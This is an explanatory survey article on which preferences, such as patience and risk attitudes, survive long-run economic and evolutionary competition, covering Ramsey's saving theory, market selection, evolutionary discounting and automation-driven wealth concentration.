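# Which preferences survive long-run competition: patience, risk attitudes and the drive to expand

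## What it means for competition to select a preference

Competition selects a preference when the agents who hold it control a growing share of resources. An agent, in this literature, is anything that makes choices and gains or loses by them, such as a person, a family, a firm, an endowment or an animal. Agents differ in how long they will wait for a reward, how much risk they will take for it and how much they want, and these differences affect how fast their holdings grow. Given enough time, a small difference in growth can leave one kind of agent with nearly everything. Economists have used this reasoning to work out who ends up owning an economy's capital and whose opinions set share prices. Biologists have used it to ask why people and animals are impatient, and writers on the long-term future have used it to ask which values would prevail if civilisation spread into space.

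### Patience, risk aversion and log utility

An agent's discount rate, ρ, measures how much less it values benefits that arrive later. At a ρ of 1.5% a year, a benefit due in twelve months is worth about 1.5% less than the same benefit today. The discount factor, β = e^(−ρ), expresses this as a multiplier, here about 0.985. A patient agent has a low ρ and a β close to 1.

Governments publish numbers of this sort. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance on comparing costs and benefits that fall in different years, gives a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years. At that rate, a benefit 20 years away counts for about half as much as one today. The rate includes 0.5% for pure time preference, or impatience, 1% for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks, and 2% because the Treasury expects people to be richer in future and so to get less out of an extra pound. For health, the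 Treasury drops the 2% because it sees no reason for the value of a year of life to fall as incomes rise. That leaves a rate of 1.5%, at which a benefit 20 years away loses only about a quarter of its value. The 1.5% rate corresponds to ρ.

Relative risk aversion, written γ, is how strongly an agent dislikes gambles over a given proportion of its wealth. Economists usually write the value of having wealth w as w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and as the logarithm of w when γ is exactly 1. Suppose a coin toss will raise an agent's wealth by half on heads and reduce it on tails. An agent with γ = 0 is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, and it will accept any loss on tails smaller than 50% of its wealth. The limit is a third of its wealth at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2, and about 14% at γ = 5.

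The case γ = 1 is called log utility. An agent with log utility values each doubling of wealth equally, so going from £20,000 to £40,000 is worth as much to it as going from £40,000 to £80,000. The Treasury's guidance assumes log utility without using the term. Its 2% for future riches is expected growth of 2% multiplied by an "elasticity" of 1.0, which is γ. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, puts the plausible range of γ for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25, with pure time preference left at 0.5%.

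Estimates from people's actual saving and investing are much more scattered. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 of them from 92 studies and found that the published figures run too high because of publication bias. After correcting for it, they put the mean at 1 in economics and somewhere between 2 and 7 in finance. So log utility, which matters a great deal for who wins repeated bets, may be close to the typical attitude or some way from it. The studies they chose also separate γ from the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which is how readily an agent postpones spending when interest rates rise. Simpler models tie the two together, and in the formula above the elasticity is just 1/γ.

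### Ingredients and currencies

Selection can act on patience or caution under the same conditions as on any other trait. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in these traits. For patience, this means that agents must differ in how patient they are, their patience must affect how fast their resources grow, and it must last or pass to whoever takes over those resources. If every heir drew a new level of patience at random, a thrifty generation could be followed by a spendthrift one, and no preference would spread for long.

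Lewontin allowed the resemblance between parents and offspring to come from either genes or culture. Selection through wealth requires even less, since a fortune can stay under one decision rule for as long as its owner lives or a trust deed holds. For this reason, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, insist that their models of markets are "distinctly not biological". They see nothing in a market that corresponds to a gene. Instead, trade moves wealth from people who follow one rule to people who follow another. People can also copy each other's rules, but Blume and Easley set that aside because learning may be much slower than trading in developed financial markets. They would expect the reverse in the housing market of Ithaca, New York, where houses change hands slowly.

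The competitors also do not have to fight over anything. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its proportion rises, even though neither deprives the other of food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several later objections to his conditions. Two variants may leave the same number of offspring on average while one of them breeds twice as fast, and the population will still change, so the relevant measure is growth per year rather than per generation. A population can also satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions and settle into a stable mixture of types, so the conditions do not guarantee a single winner.

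Studies of savers, gamblers and traders usually measure success by wealth. Biologists count descendants, and people who write about expansion count land or, in the far future, star systems. Success by one measure does not guarantee success by another, since a childless saver may grow very rich and leave no descendants. For each measure, researchers track an agent's share of the total, such as its wealth as a fraction of everyone's wealth. An agent vanishes if its share goes to zero, survives if it does not, and dominates if its share goes to one.

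Shares can move a long way on a small difference in growth. Take two equal fortunes that both earn 5% a year. One owner spends 2% of her wealth each year and the other spends 3%, so the fortunes grow at 3% and 2%. With continuous compounding, the ratio between them after t years is

e^((0.03 − 0.02)t).

After 70 years that is about 2 to 1, a lead that one bad investment could wipe out. After 700 years the exponent is 7 and the ratio is about 1,100 to 1, which gives the thriftier owner more than 99.9% of their combined wealth. (If the interest arrives once a year, the ratio is nearer 925 to 1.)

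The slower fortune has grown to 1.2 million times its original size, but its owner is still vanishing, in the sense that their share of total wealth is approaching zero. The faster one has multiplied more than a billion times. Physical limits would prevent any real economy from sustaining that growth, but the ratio between the fortunes depends only on the gap between their growth rates, so rates of 1% and zero would also produce a ratio of 1,100 to 1 over the same period. A poor start mostly delays the outcome. A family that starts with a millionth of its rival's wealth, but whose wealth grows one percentage point faster each year, catches up in about 1,400 years.

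### Results without motives

That arithmetic is the same whatever the first owner's reason for spending so little. She could be a miser, a philanthropist saving for a distant cause, or someone who never got round to buying anything. Selection acts on what agents do, so it affects a preference only through the behaviour the preference leads to in a particular setting.

The economist Armen Alchian made this point about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, although no traveller planned anything. An onlooker might well think that the travellers still driving had planned ahead. If the petrol were moved to another road, a different set of travellers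 would get going, although none of them had changed route.

Alchian also emphasized luck, using an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If heirs took over the games, a dozen or so would still be going after a thousand years. A firm may therefore last a century by luck alone. To infer anything from its survival, one needs to know how many firms started out and how large and frequent their risks were. The same information is needed before attributing an old fortune to the preferences of the family that owns it.

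He also set a low standard for success. A firm succeeds by making a profit, which only requires it to do better than its actual rivals. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) conclude that selection can only choose among the kinds of behaviour already present. A profit-maximising firm can win only if one exists, and a perfectly patient saver can end up with all the wealth only if there is such a saver in the market.

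### From the theory of the firm to the market selection hypothesis

Darwin credited the economist Malthus with part of his inspiration, but according to Blume and Easley, economists made no sustained use of natural selection until after the Second World War. They took it up in a dispute about firms. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profits, and critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to make the necessary calculations. Alchian answered that economists could predict which firms would prosper without assuming that managers made these calculations. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's paper, relates that he came to the problem of uncertainty through military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. Both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation have since claimed him as one of their own.

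Defenders of the assumption that firms maximise profit had to claim more than Alchian did. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that when firms compete actively, the only long-run survivors will be those that have come close to the best possible position, by luck or by skill. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he concluded that economists could then predict firms' aggregate behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximise its long-run profit. The argument is best known from Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman compares firms to leaves that lie on a tree as if each had worked out where the sunlight falls, and to an expert billiard player who shoots as if he had solved the equations. He argues that if a manager's decisions happen to resemble informed maximisation, even through habit or chance, "the business will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand".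 Otherwise, it loses resources and survives only as long as it has outside support.

Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization". In other words, economists should model the selection process and see what results.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models competition among firms whose owners can invest only in their own firms, out of past earnings. Under reasonable conditions only profit-maximising firms survive, as Friedman said. But it doesn't follow that economists can use the ordinary theory to describe the long run, because the economy need not end up looking like the textbook one. As money flows into the more profitable firms, they produce more, prices change, and a different technology becomes the profitable one.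 If prices respond strongly enough to output, capital can move between firms in cycles for ever, and in one of the paper's examples the economy as a whole produces less than it could.

Paul Cootner made a similar argument about investors in 1964. If some traders consistently forecast share prices better than the rest, he wrote, they would grow rich, their forecasts would have more influence on the market, and prices would move towards true values. Blume and Easley later named this idea the "market selection hypothesis". For traders, the hypothesis is that markets shift wealth towards those with more accurate beliefs, until those traders set prices. Since the 1990s, theorists have proved it for some markets, where survival also depends on patience, and disproved it for others.

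### What survivors need not be

The word "fitness" makes it tempting to think well of the survivors. The models give little reason to.

The survivors of competition need not be rational. Blume and Easley describe work on firms with random profits whose owners want the largest expected total of discounted dividends, which is a sensible aim. These owners pay themselves everything above a certain level of reserves. Because reserves are capped, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm, and such a run almost surely comes eventually. Firms that hold more back serve that aim less well but have some chance of lasting forever. Among investors, too, a rule that fits a consistent set of preferences can make wealth grow more slowly than a rule that fits none, and investors who follow the slower rule can lose everything to those who follow the faster one.

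The preferences that survive need not benefit anyone else either. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer considers firms with market power, which can affect their rivals' profits as well as their own. Such a firm may give up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more. This lowers its own chance of survival, but it can still outlast rivals that only try to maximise profit.

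Owners who lose this competition may be no worse off by their own preferences. In Blume and Easley's model of firms, if two owners earn the same return, the one with the lower discount factor spends more of her revenue each year and reinvests less, so her share of the economy's capital falls towards zero. She could have followed the survivor's saving plan at any point, but she preferred her own.

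## Saving: how the most patient owners come to hold the capital

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey calculated how much of its income a nation should save. For most of the article he assumed that nobody discounts the future, and he attributed discounting to "weakness of the imagination". On the last two pages he let families discount at different rates and asked how much wealth each would end up with. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the highest rate of enjoyment that any amount of wealth can buy.

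### Comparing two rates

A household can spend a pound today or lend it at an interest rate r and spend slightly more later. It discounts later benefits at a rate ρ, so waiting is worthwhile if r is higher than ρ. The household then spends less at first and more each year as its wealth grows. If r is lower than ρ, it spends heavily at first and runs its wealth down.

In Ramsey's equations, the value of one more pound of spending falls over time at the rate r − ρ. For a household with relative risk aversion γ, this means that consumption grows each year at the rate

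(r − ρ)/γ,

which is just r − ρ under log utility. The model contains no risk, so γ serves only to measure how readily the household shifts consumption over time. A high γ slows the change without altering its direction.

All this saving lowers the interest rate. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return on capital falls as households accumulate it. Suppose three households discount at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the interest rate starts at 4%. In outline, all three save at first, which pushes the rate down. Once it drops below 3%, the third household starts to run down its wealth, but the other two keep saving and the rate keeps falling. Below 2%, the second household does the same. The first stops adding to its capital only when the rate reaches 1%. The rate can't stay below 1%, because all three households would then be consuming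 their capital, which would become scarcer and earn more.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, formalized this reasoning for households that can save but not borrow. He proved that such an economy has exactly one state in which nothing changes from year to year. In that state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household spends all its wages. The interest rate, after allowing for wear and tear on the capital, equals the most patient household's discount rate.

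In Ramsey's own version, more than one family can end up holding the capital. He assumed that a finite income is enough for bliss, so a patient family stops saving once it reaches that income. The interest rate can then stay above the lowest discount rate in the population, and every family whose discount rate is below the interest rate joins the upper class. The single-winner result depends on an assumption in the version economists use now, that a little more consumption is always worth something. The most patient household therefore keeps saving until the interest rate falls to its own discount rate, and at that rate no other household wants to hold capital.

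### An impatient household that can borrow

Suppose an economy has no growth and nearly every household discounts the future at 1% a year, so the interest rate has settled at 1%. One household discounts at 3%. It has log utility, earns £20,000 a year for ever, starts with no assets, and can borrow as much as its future wages can repay.

At 1% interest, those future wages are worth £2 million today. A household with log utility spends a fraction ρ of its total wealth each year, future wages included. Here ρ is 3%, so the household spends £60,000 in the first year and borrows £40,000 of it. Its consumption then changes at the rate r − ρ, or −2% a year, and so halves every 35 years. After 55 years it is spending £20,000, the same as its wage, and owes £1.33 million. After 350 years it is spending about £55 a year, its debt is close to £2 million, and almost the whole wage goes on interest. The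 household foresees this and prefers it to any other plan it could afford.

The patient households meanwhile spend the same amount every year. If output were fixed and both kinds of household consumed equally at the start, the interest rate would begin at 2%, between their discount rates. Patient households would at first raise their consumption by 1% a year while impatient ones cut theirs by 1%. The gap between these growth rates would stay at 2 percentage points, because both kinds face the same interest rate and only their discount rates differ. After 35 years, the patient households would account for two thirds of all consumption.

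No real lender would let a family borrow against its descendants' wages for centuries. Ramsey assumed that impatient families would borrow as much as their credit allowed. He suggested that the simplest limit was a debt that left them just enough to live on after paying the interest, which is the source of his "subsistence level". Under Becker's ban on borrowing, the household in the example would live on its £20,000 a year forever, missing several decades of high spending but avoiding the poverty that follows.

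Impatient people who lose all their capital can therefore still consume out of their wages. If wages make up 70% of income and half of the workers are impatient, the impatient half goes on consuming 35% of output while owning no capital. With unlimited credit, their share of consumption would vanish too.

### Whether the economy gets there

Becker showed where an economy could come to rest, but not that it would get there. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it would in a model with continuous time, as in Ramsey's article. The households in their model live for ever, earn the same wage, can't borrow and correctly foresee all future wages and interest rates. One household is more patient than all the rest. Whatever the initial distribution of wealth, this household owns all the capital after some finite date. Wages, the interest rate and every household's consumption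 also converge to their values in Becker's resting state.

One step of the proof shows why an impatient household cannot keep its savings. Suppose it held some capital at every moment from a certain date onwards. Over long periods, the interest rate cannot stay far enough above the most patient household's discount rate to reward anyone less patient for waiting, so the household's consumption would have to shrink towards zero. But the household could always spend at least its wage, so a plan that brings consumption close to zero while it still has savings cannot be its best one. The household must therefore run out of capital again and again, and Mitra and Sorger go on to show that from some date it never holds any. The theorem does not include an estimate of how long this takes.

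If time moves in steps instead, with households making one decision per step, the result can fail. Mitra and Sorger review the exceptions. Under standard assumptions, economists have proved only that each impatient household runs out of capital infinitely often, though it may rebuild some in between. Michael Stern constructed an economy in which impatient households' capital doesn't tend towards zero. In an example by Becker, Dubey and Mitra, the most patient household keeps running out of capital too. In other examples, the economy settles into cycles or behaves chaotically, even when the most patient household holds all the capital.

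An impatient household has no reason to hold capital for ever if wages are steady and the interest rate is low and steady. It may have a reason to if wages and interest rates swing from one period to the next, since it can then save for a lean period or a profitable one. In continuous time, the total capital stock can't jump, and Mitra and Sorger prove that such swings die out. Factories and housing change gradually in real economies, which is a reason to give the continuous-time model more weight. Its other assumptions are much less realistic, especially the assumption that the same households go on for ever with the same discount rates.

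### Newcomers, death and heirs

Ramsey's immortal families stand in for parents who care about their descendants as they do about themselves, and whose descendants discount at the same rate. He also worked out the opposite case, in which people care nothing for their heirs. They start work with no capital, buy an annuity with their savings and die with nothing. Those who discount at less than the interest rate save when young and spend their savings later, while those who discount at more than the interest rate borrow when young and repay when old. At any moment the patient own more, but they leave nothing to their heirs, so no family's share can build up over centuries.

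In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (1998), Andolfatto and Redekop bring back inherited wealth but not inherited patience. People face a constant risk of death, and an heir receives the whole fortune along with a discount factor drawn at random. People do not value what they leave behind, so the risk of death makes them less willing to save. At an interest rate of 5%, someone who expected to live forever would accumulate wealth if their discount rate was below 5%. With a 2% chance of dying each year, their discount rate would have to be below about 2.9%.

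As long as some heirs fall on each side of that line, the distribution of wealth becomes stable. Patient people are richer on average, but a person's wealth at any time also depends on what they inherited. If they live long enough, patient people retire on investment income, while impatient people end up with only their wages. Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents does not hold, so a thrifty family's fortune lasts only until an impatient heir inherits it.

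Andolfatto and Redekop say they can reproduce any distribution of wealth by adjusting the spread of patience, so matching the real distribution is weak evidence that patience explains it. Age allows a stronger test of the model, because it makes definite predictions about who should be rich at each stage of life.

Andolfatto and Redekop discuss another way to avoid total concentration, proposed by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey, in which people become less patient as they grow richer. Poor households would save and rich ones would spend, and if all had the same preferences, they would end up equally wealthy. Andolfatto and Redekop reject this because they see no sign that people save less as their wealth grows. Studies of American households have found that the rich save more than the poor.

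In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) study population growth in an economy where new agents keep arriving with no wealth and existing agents take no account of them. In equilibrium, depending on the economy's circumstances, either the most patient agents own everything, as Ramsey conjectured, or less patient agents also hold some capital.

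The second kind of equilibrium is possible because the arrival of newcomers keeps the interest rate up. Newcomers have no capital, so the stock must keep growing to maintain the amount per head. The most patient agents will save enough for this only if the interest rate stays above their discount rate. If it also stays above the discount rate of the next most patient agents, they save too. Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from the first kind of equilibrium to the second. So ordinary government policy can determine whether the most patient agents hold all the capital or only a larger share.

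There is some evidence that patience and ownership go together across countries, which last longer than people do. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* uses large international surveys of economic preferences and finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting trade and income surpluses, and so build up assets abroad. This is consistent with Ramsey's argument, but a correlation across countries can't establish that patience is the cause, and the finding falls far short of the most patient country owning all the world's capital.

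### When machines can do all the work

Two things protect the impatient in Becker's model. The interest rate falls as the patient save, which eventually stops the patient from getting richer, and everyone keeps earning a wage. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robotics would remove both protections.

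Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed people to work them, so extra machines have lowered the return on capital and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But if robots could do any job, including building more robots, more capital would keep its value without more workers. The owners of capital would then collect nearly all income.

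In terms of Ramsey's rule, the interest rate no longer falls to anyone's discount rate. If it stays at 10%, wages are negligible, and two households with log utility have discount rates of 1% and 3%, their fortunes grow at 9% and 7% a year. Unlike in Becker's model, the impatient household never runs out of capital, but its share of the total still goes to zero. Because wages are negligible, its share of consumption does too. An interest rate of 50% would not speed this up, because only the gap between the growth rates matters, and that would still be two percentage points.

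By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of American households already own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, Trammell and Patel estimate that income inequality would level off at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people persistently saved more than others, "for whatever reason", inequality would keep rising.

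Albrecht's (2026) reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that he kept losing track of the parts of this argument, which include how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ between investors and who really pays a tax. Selection through saving needs only some of those parts: returns must not fall much as capital accumulates, wages must become unimportant, and differences in saving must last.

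According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth once automation goes far enough. Trammell and Patel's version of this claim assumes that customers would accept a machine substitute for any work people now do. If people insisted on human performers or carers, and spent a growing share of their income on them, wages could remain important and some of the old protection would survive.

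It is harder to say whether differences in saving would last, because fortunes would still pass to heirs. Trammell and Patel observe that families have periodically squandered their wealth, and that this has limited how long fortunes last. In a fully automated economy, squandering would be the only limit, and a family that lost its fortune this way could not rebuild it, because its members would have no wages to save. Random differences between heirs keep wealth spread across families in Andolfatto and Redekop's model, but they would not do so in this economy. Fortunes would drift apart, and the families that happened to have the thriftiest heirs would end up the richest.

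Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital, and a growing share of income to go to charitable foundations that spend slowly. American law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, a minimum that Trammell and Patel call "close to meaningless" if interest rates are many times higher. A foundation could still grow at such rates, but the wealth of a private owner who earned the same return and spent only 1% a year would grow 4 percentage points faster. The foundation's wealth relative to the owner's would halve about every 17 years.

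According to the essay, the earth will end up belonging to those who start out richest, who are most patient "or act that way by saving a lot", who take the right amount of risk, and who can bind themselves and their heirs to carry on. One reader commented that AIs might end up with the capital rather than anyone's descendants, because new kinds of asset would appear quickly and AIs would know more about them than human investors. The reader also objected that the essay treats preferences as fixed, although culture keeps reshaping them. That objection applies to every model that relies on a discount rate lasting for centuries.

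Governments could also intervene. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive and internationally coordinated tax on capital. They admit it would slow growth and be hard to enforce, since owners can move new investment abroad. They also consider requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which would forbid the high saving rates that let patient owners pull ahead. If any such policy permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, saving would no longer determine who dominates in the long run. They think the people with the highest birth rates could then dominate instead.

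## Reproduction: what discount rate natural selection favours

Among savers, the household with the lowest discount rate ends up with the capital, but natural selection has produced people who often take a small reward today over a larger one next year. A gene spreads when its carriers leave many descendants who also carry it. A delayed benefit can do less to spread the gene because the carrier may die before the benefit arrives, or it may go to a child who didn't inherit the gene. The population may also have grown in the meantime, so an extra birth would make up a smaller share of it.

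Researchers work out the discount rate that selection favours by finding the rate of exchange between present and future benefits at which a gene neither spreads nor dies out. Suppose people would leave the same number of descendants whether they ate one meal now or one and a half meals next year. A gene that made its carriers hold out for two meals next year would make them refuse some trades that would increase their number of descendants, while one that made them settle for one and a quarter would make them accept trades that reduce it. In the long run, selection should therefore make people indifferent between one meal now and one and a half next year.

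### Children who are copies of their parents

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, used this approach to study how much one generation should save for the next. In their model, the population grows until the environment can sustain no more people. Selection then favours lineages that follow the "golden rule", saving the amount that keeps consumption per head as high as possible for every generation. A lineage that saves less leaves its descendants poorer, while one that saves more has less to live on because it spends so much on maintaining its capital. The favoured lineages act as if they cared about every future generation as much as their own, so their ρ between generations is zero.

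This result doesn't explain human impatience, because it favours the same patience that saving does. It also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that consuming more means leaving more descendants, which Collins (2011) discusses in *Consumption and fitness*. The second is that children are genetically identical to their parents.

If the population keeps growing, people in this kind of model discount at the rate of population growth, because a child born later makes up a smaller fraction of everyone alive. The geneticist Ronald Fisher had already reached the same conclusion. Collins's *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* quotes his observation that even thinly settled countries did not seem to grow as fast as money lent at interest.

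### Children who carry half the genes

The anthropologist Alan Rogers added sexual reproduction in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). If a rare gene makes a woman save a little more for her daughter, she gives up some food now, and her daughter gets the proceeds when she reaches her mother's current age. The daughter will then have as many childbearing years ahead of her as her mother has now, so the food will do as much for her survival and future births as it would have done for her mother's. But she has only a 50% chance of carrying the gene.

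The gene therefore breaks even only if the investment doubles in one generation. If the population is growing, the return has to make up for that too. With an interest rate r, a generation of T years and population growth g, the condition is

e^(rT) = 2e^(gT), which gives r = (ln 2)/T + g.

Over most of human history, g was close to zero. Rogers takes T from records of Taiwan in 1906, where mothers were 28.9 years old on average when their daughters were born, and gets a rate of 2.4% a year. Grandchildren carry a quarter of a person's genes but come two generations later, so the annual rate is the same for them. If children were exact copies of their parent, ln 2 would become ln 1, which is zero, and the formula would reduce to Hansson and Stuart's result.

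Rogers also predicted that real interest rates would stay near 2%. If investments paid more than that, people would save more or raise larger families until the return came down. He thought this prediction matched actual rates reasonably well.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, support the general approach but reject the 2% figure. A woman who gives birth at 20 can save for a daughter who will be 20 in twenty years, and savings must earn 3.5% a year to double in that time. A woman who gives birth at 30 has thirty years, so she needs only 2.3%. No single interest rate can leave both women indifferent. At 3%, the older mother should save more and the younger one shouldn't save for this purpose at all.

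They also constructed an example in which no mother makes the kind of transfer Rogers relied on. People in it live for at most three periods and have food to spare only at age two. A mother of that age can provide food for her newborns to eat at age one, or for a one-year-old to eat at age two. If the return is too low to justify providing for the one-year-old, she provides only for the newborns. The discount rate then depends on how much food improves survival at each age, and the factor of two is no longer enough to determine it.

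Rogers also made an error in how he valued children. He used Ronald Fisher's "reproductive value", a person's expected number of future offspring, discounted by population growth, which treats all offspring as alike. But a child whose mother has saved for it is more likely to survive than one whose mother hasn't, and in the example, parents who follow Rogers's measure save too little.

As Rogers argued, a parent's preferences should still add up the reproductive value of everyone her choice affects, with half weight on a child's. But it's much less clear that this makes her impatient. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) models parents who divide food between their own survival and that of their newborns. Parents who reproduce sexually keep more for themselves than parents who produce exact copies. They are therefore more likely to survive at every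 age, which gives them more reason to wait. On balance, sexual reproduction may well make people more patient.

### Death, population growth and shared catastrophes

A woman who puts off having a child for a year may die first. If she lives, her child joins a larger population. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) show that when each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting future births at

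ρ = mortality rate + population growth rate.

In this derivation, which leaves out sexual reproduction, ρ is 4% if 3% of people die each year and the population grows by 1%. A rise in mortality that affects all ages equally leaves ρ unchanged if birth rates stay the same, because population growth falls by the same amount. Over hundreds of thousands of years, average growth must have been close to zero, so ρ should roughly equal mortality. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of hunter-gatherer mortality that run from 1% a year at age ten to 4% at sixty. Studies of people today have produced discount rates as high as 12% to 20%.

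To narrow the gap, researchers look at risks that strike everyone at once, such as epidemics and droughts. Collins gives an extreme example in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, in which a population either doubles or dies out each year and its expected size stays constant. If everyone dies, it doesn't matter how patient anyone was. Whenever anyone survives, the population has doubled every year, so selection favours people who value a birth next year at half a birth now.

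Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work through a milder case with the birth rates of the Ache, a people of Paraguay who were hunter-gatherers. At those birth rates, a population would grow by about 5.5% a year if nobody died before the end of their childbearing years. Suppose 2% of people die in a normal year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that only 3% survive. Long-run growth is then zero, but the population grows by 3.5% in normal years, and adding the 2% mortality gives a ρ of 5.5%. The disasters don't reduce ρ, because they kill the same fraction of patient and impatient people. They add only about one percentage point to anyone's yearly risk of dying, so discounting for mortality alone would give a rate of about 3%.

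There is little evidence that such disasters happened often enough. Robson and Robalino mention a genetic study which found that, somewhat less than a million years ago, the number of ancestors of modern humans fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 and stayed there for roughly 100,000 years. That was a single long collapse, but the example needs a sudden one every century on average. Halving the population every twenty years or so would also be enough. They point out that disasters as rare as one a century could have left no trace in the geological record.

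Robson and Robalino say that a rate of about 5% would cover most estimates from outside the laboratory. Experiments often find higher rates, but Robson and Robalino doubt that these apply outside the laboratory. They suggest that subjects who find the choices hard to work out may appear more impatient than they are. That could be right, but it means the theory fits the evidence best when the highest measurements are left out. One also cannot simply add Rogers's 2% to the 5%, because sexual reproduction may lower the rate.

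Foragers can neither save food nor borrow it, but Robson and Robalino argue that they would still need a discount rate because adults feed children for many years, which amounts to a very large loan from one generation to the next. Robson and Robalino also expect selection to have made patience adjustable, so that people become more or less patient depending on the conditions they live in.

### Impatience at different ages

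Most of these models imply that people should discount at different rates as they age. Rogers calculated these rates using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah. A woman of 20 should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year, but one twenty years away at an average of 3.2% a year, so the later benefit is worth 53% of the same benefit now. For delays of more than fifty years, the rate settles near 2% at every age. Young adults are the most impatient because the years just ahead are their most fertile, while children under about twelve should discount only slowly. Rogers saw high crime rates among young adults as support for the prediction that they are the most impatient.

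Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, reach a different conclusion about children. Their unit of measurement is energy, which a body can use for growth, survival or reproduction. A child who eats more today grows bigger and can gather more food tomorrow, so the gains from early food compound, somewhat like interest. A growing child should therefore discount heavily. After growth stops, the discount rate depends on mortality, population growth and the energy needed to have a child. They conclude that discount rates are likely to be U-shaped over a lifetime, high in childhood and old age and lower in between. Parents who feed their children flatten the curve somewhat.

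Robson and colleagues compare discount rates with mortality instead. In their model, young adults discount more steeply than their low risk of death would justify, and older adults less steeply than their high risk would. Since the models disagree about children and measure impatience in different units, a survey that found one age group more impatient than another would do little to support the evolutionary approach as a whole.

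Rogers's rates also don't explain a familiar kind of impatience, in which someone plans on Monday to diet on Tuesday but eats cake when Tuesday comes. His rates fall as benefits get further away in time, as discount rates do in many experiments, but they depend almost entirely on the age at which a benefit arrives. A person would therefore make the same trade between a benefit at 30 and one at 35 whether they were choosing at 20 or at 25.

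### Seven centuries of falling interest rates

Rogers assumed that human patience had already reached its evolutionary equilibrium. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2022) argues that it has been rising for centuries and still is. The paper starts from the long fall in interest rates. In Schmelzing's global series, the real rate fell from 11% to 12% in the fourteenth century to 2% to 3% now. The return on English land fell from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1% or 2%.

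By Ramsey's rule, faster consumption growth goes with a higher interest rate unless ρ falls. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. If they fell anyway, ρ must have fallen.

Stefanski and Trew's explanation has three premises: people differ in patience, children tend to resemble their parents in it, and patient people have more children. Studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families have found the resemblance between parents and children. For the third premise, Stefanski and Trew cite the Bangladeshi data, a German household survey and comparisons between countries.

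The model contains 10,000 dynasties, each with its own discount factor, which every child inherits exactly. Parents enjoy having children and also treat them as a form of saving, so more patient parents have more children. Each generation, the ratio of any two dynasties' populations is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors. A dynasty whose discount rate ρ is one percentage point lower than another's therefore grows one percentage point faster.

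No surveys of patience exist from 1300, so Stefanski and Trew start their model in 2000 and run it backwards. They set the spread of discount factors in 2000 to match Danish experiments and a global survey, and the average to match long-run returns on shares. In their model, the average discount factor corresponds to a discount rate ρ of about 13% a year in 1300 and 6% in 2000.

They isolate the effect of selection by comparing this model with one in which everybody is equally patient. In three versions of the model, selection lowers the interest rate by between 6.6 and 7.7 percentage points from 1325 to 2000. Schmelzing's series fell by 6.8 points over the same period, so by this measure selection explains the whole decline. But the series is erratic, and a trend line through it falls by 10.9 points, of which selection accounts for 59% to 67%.

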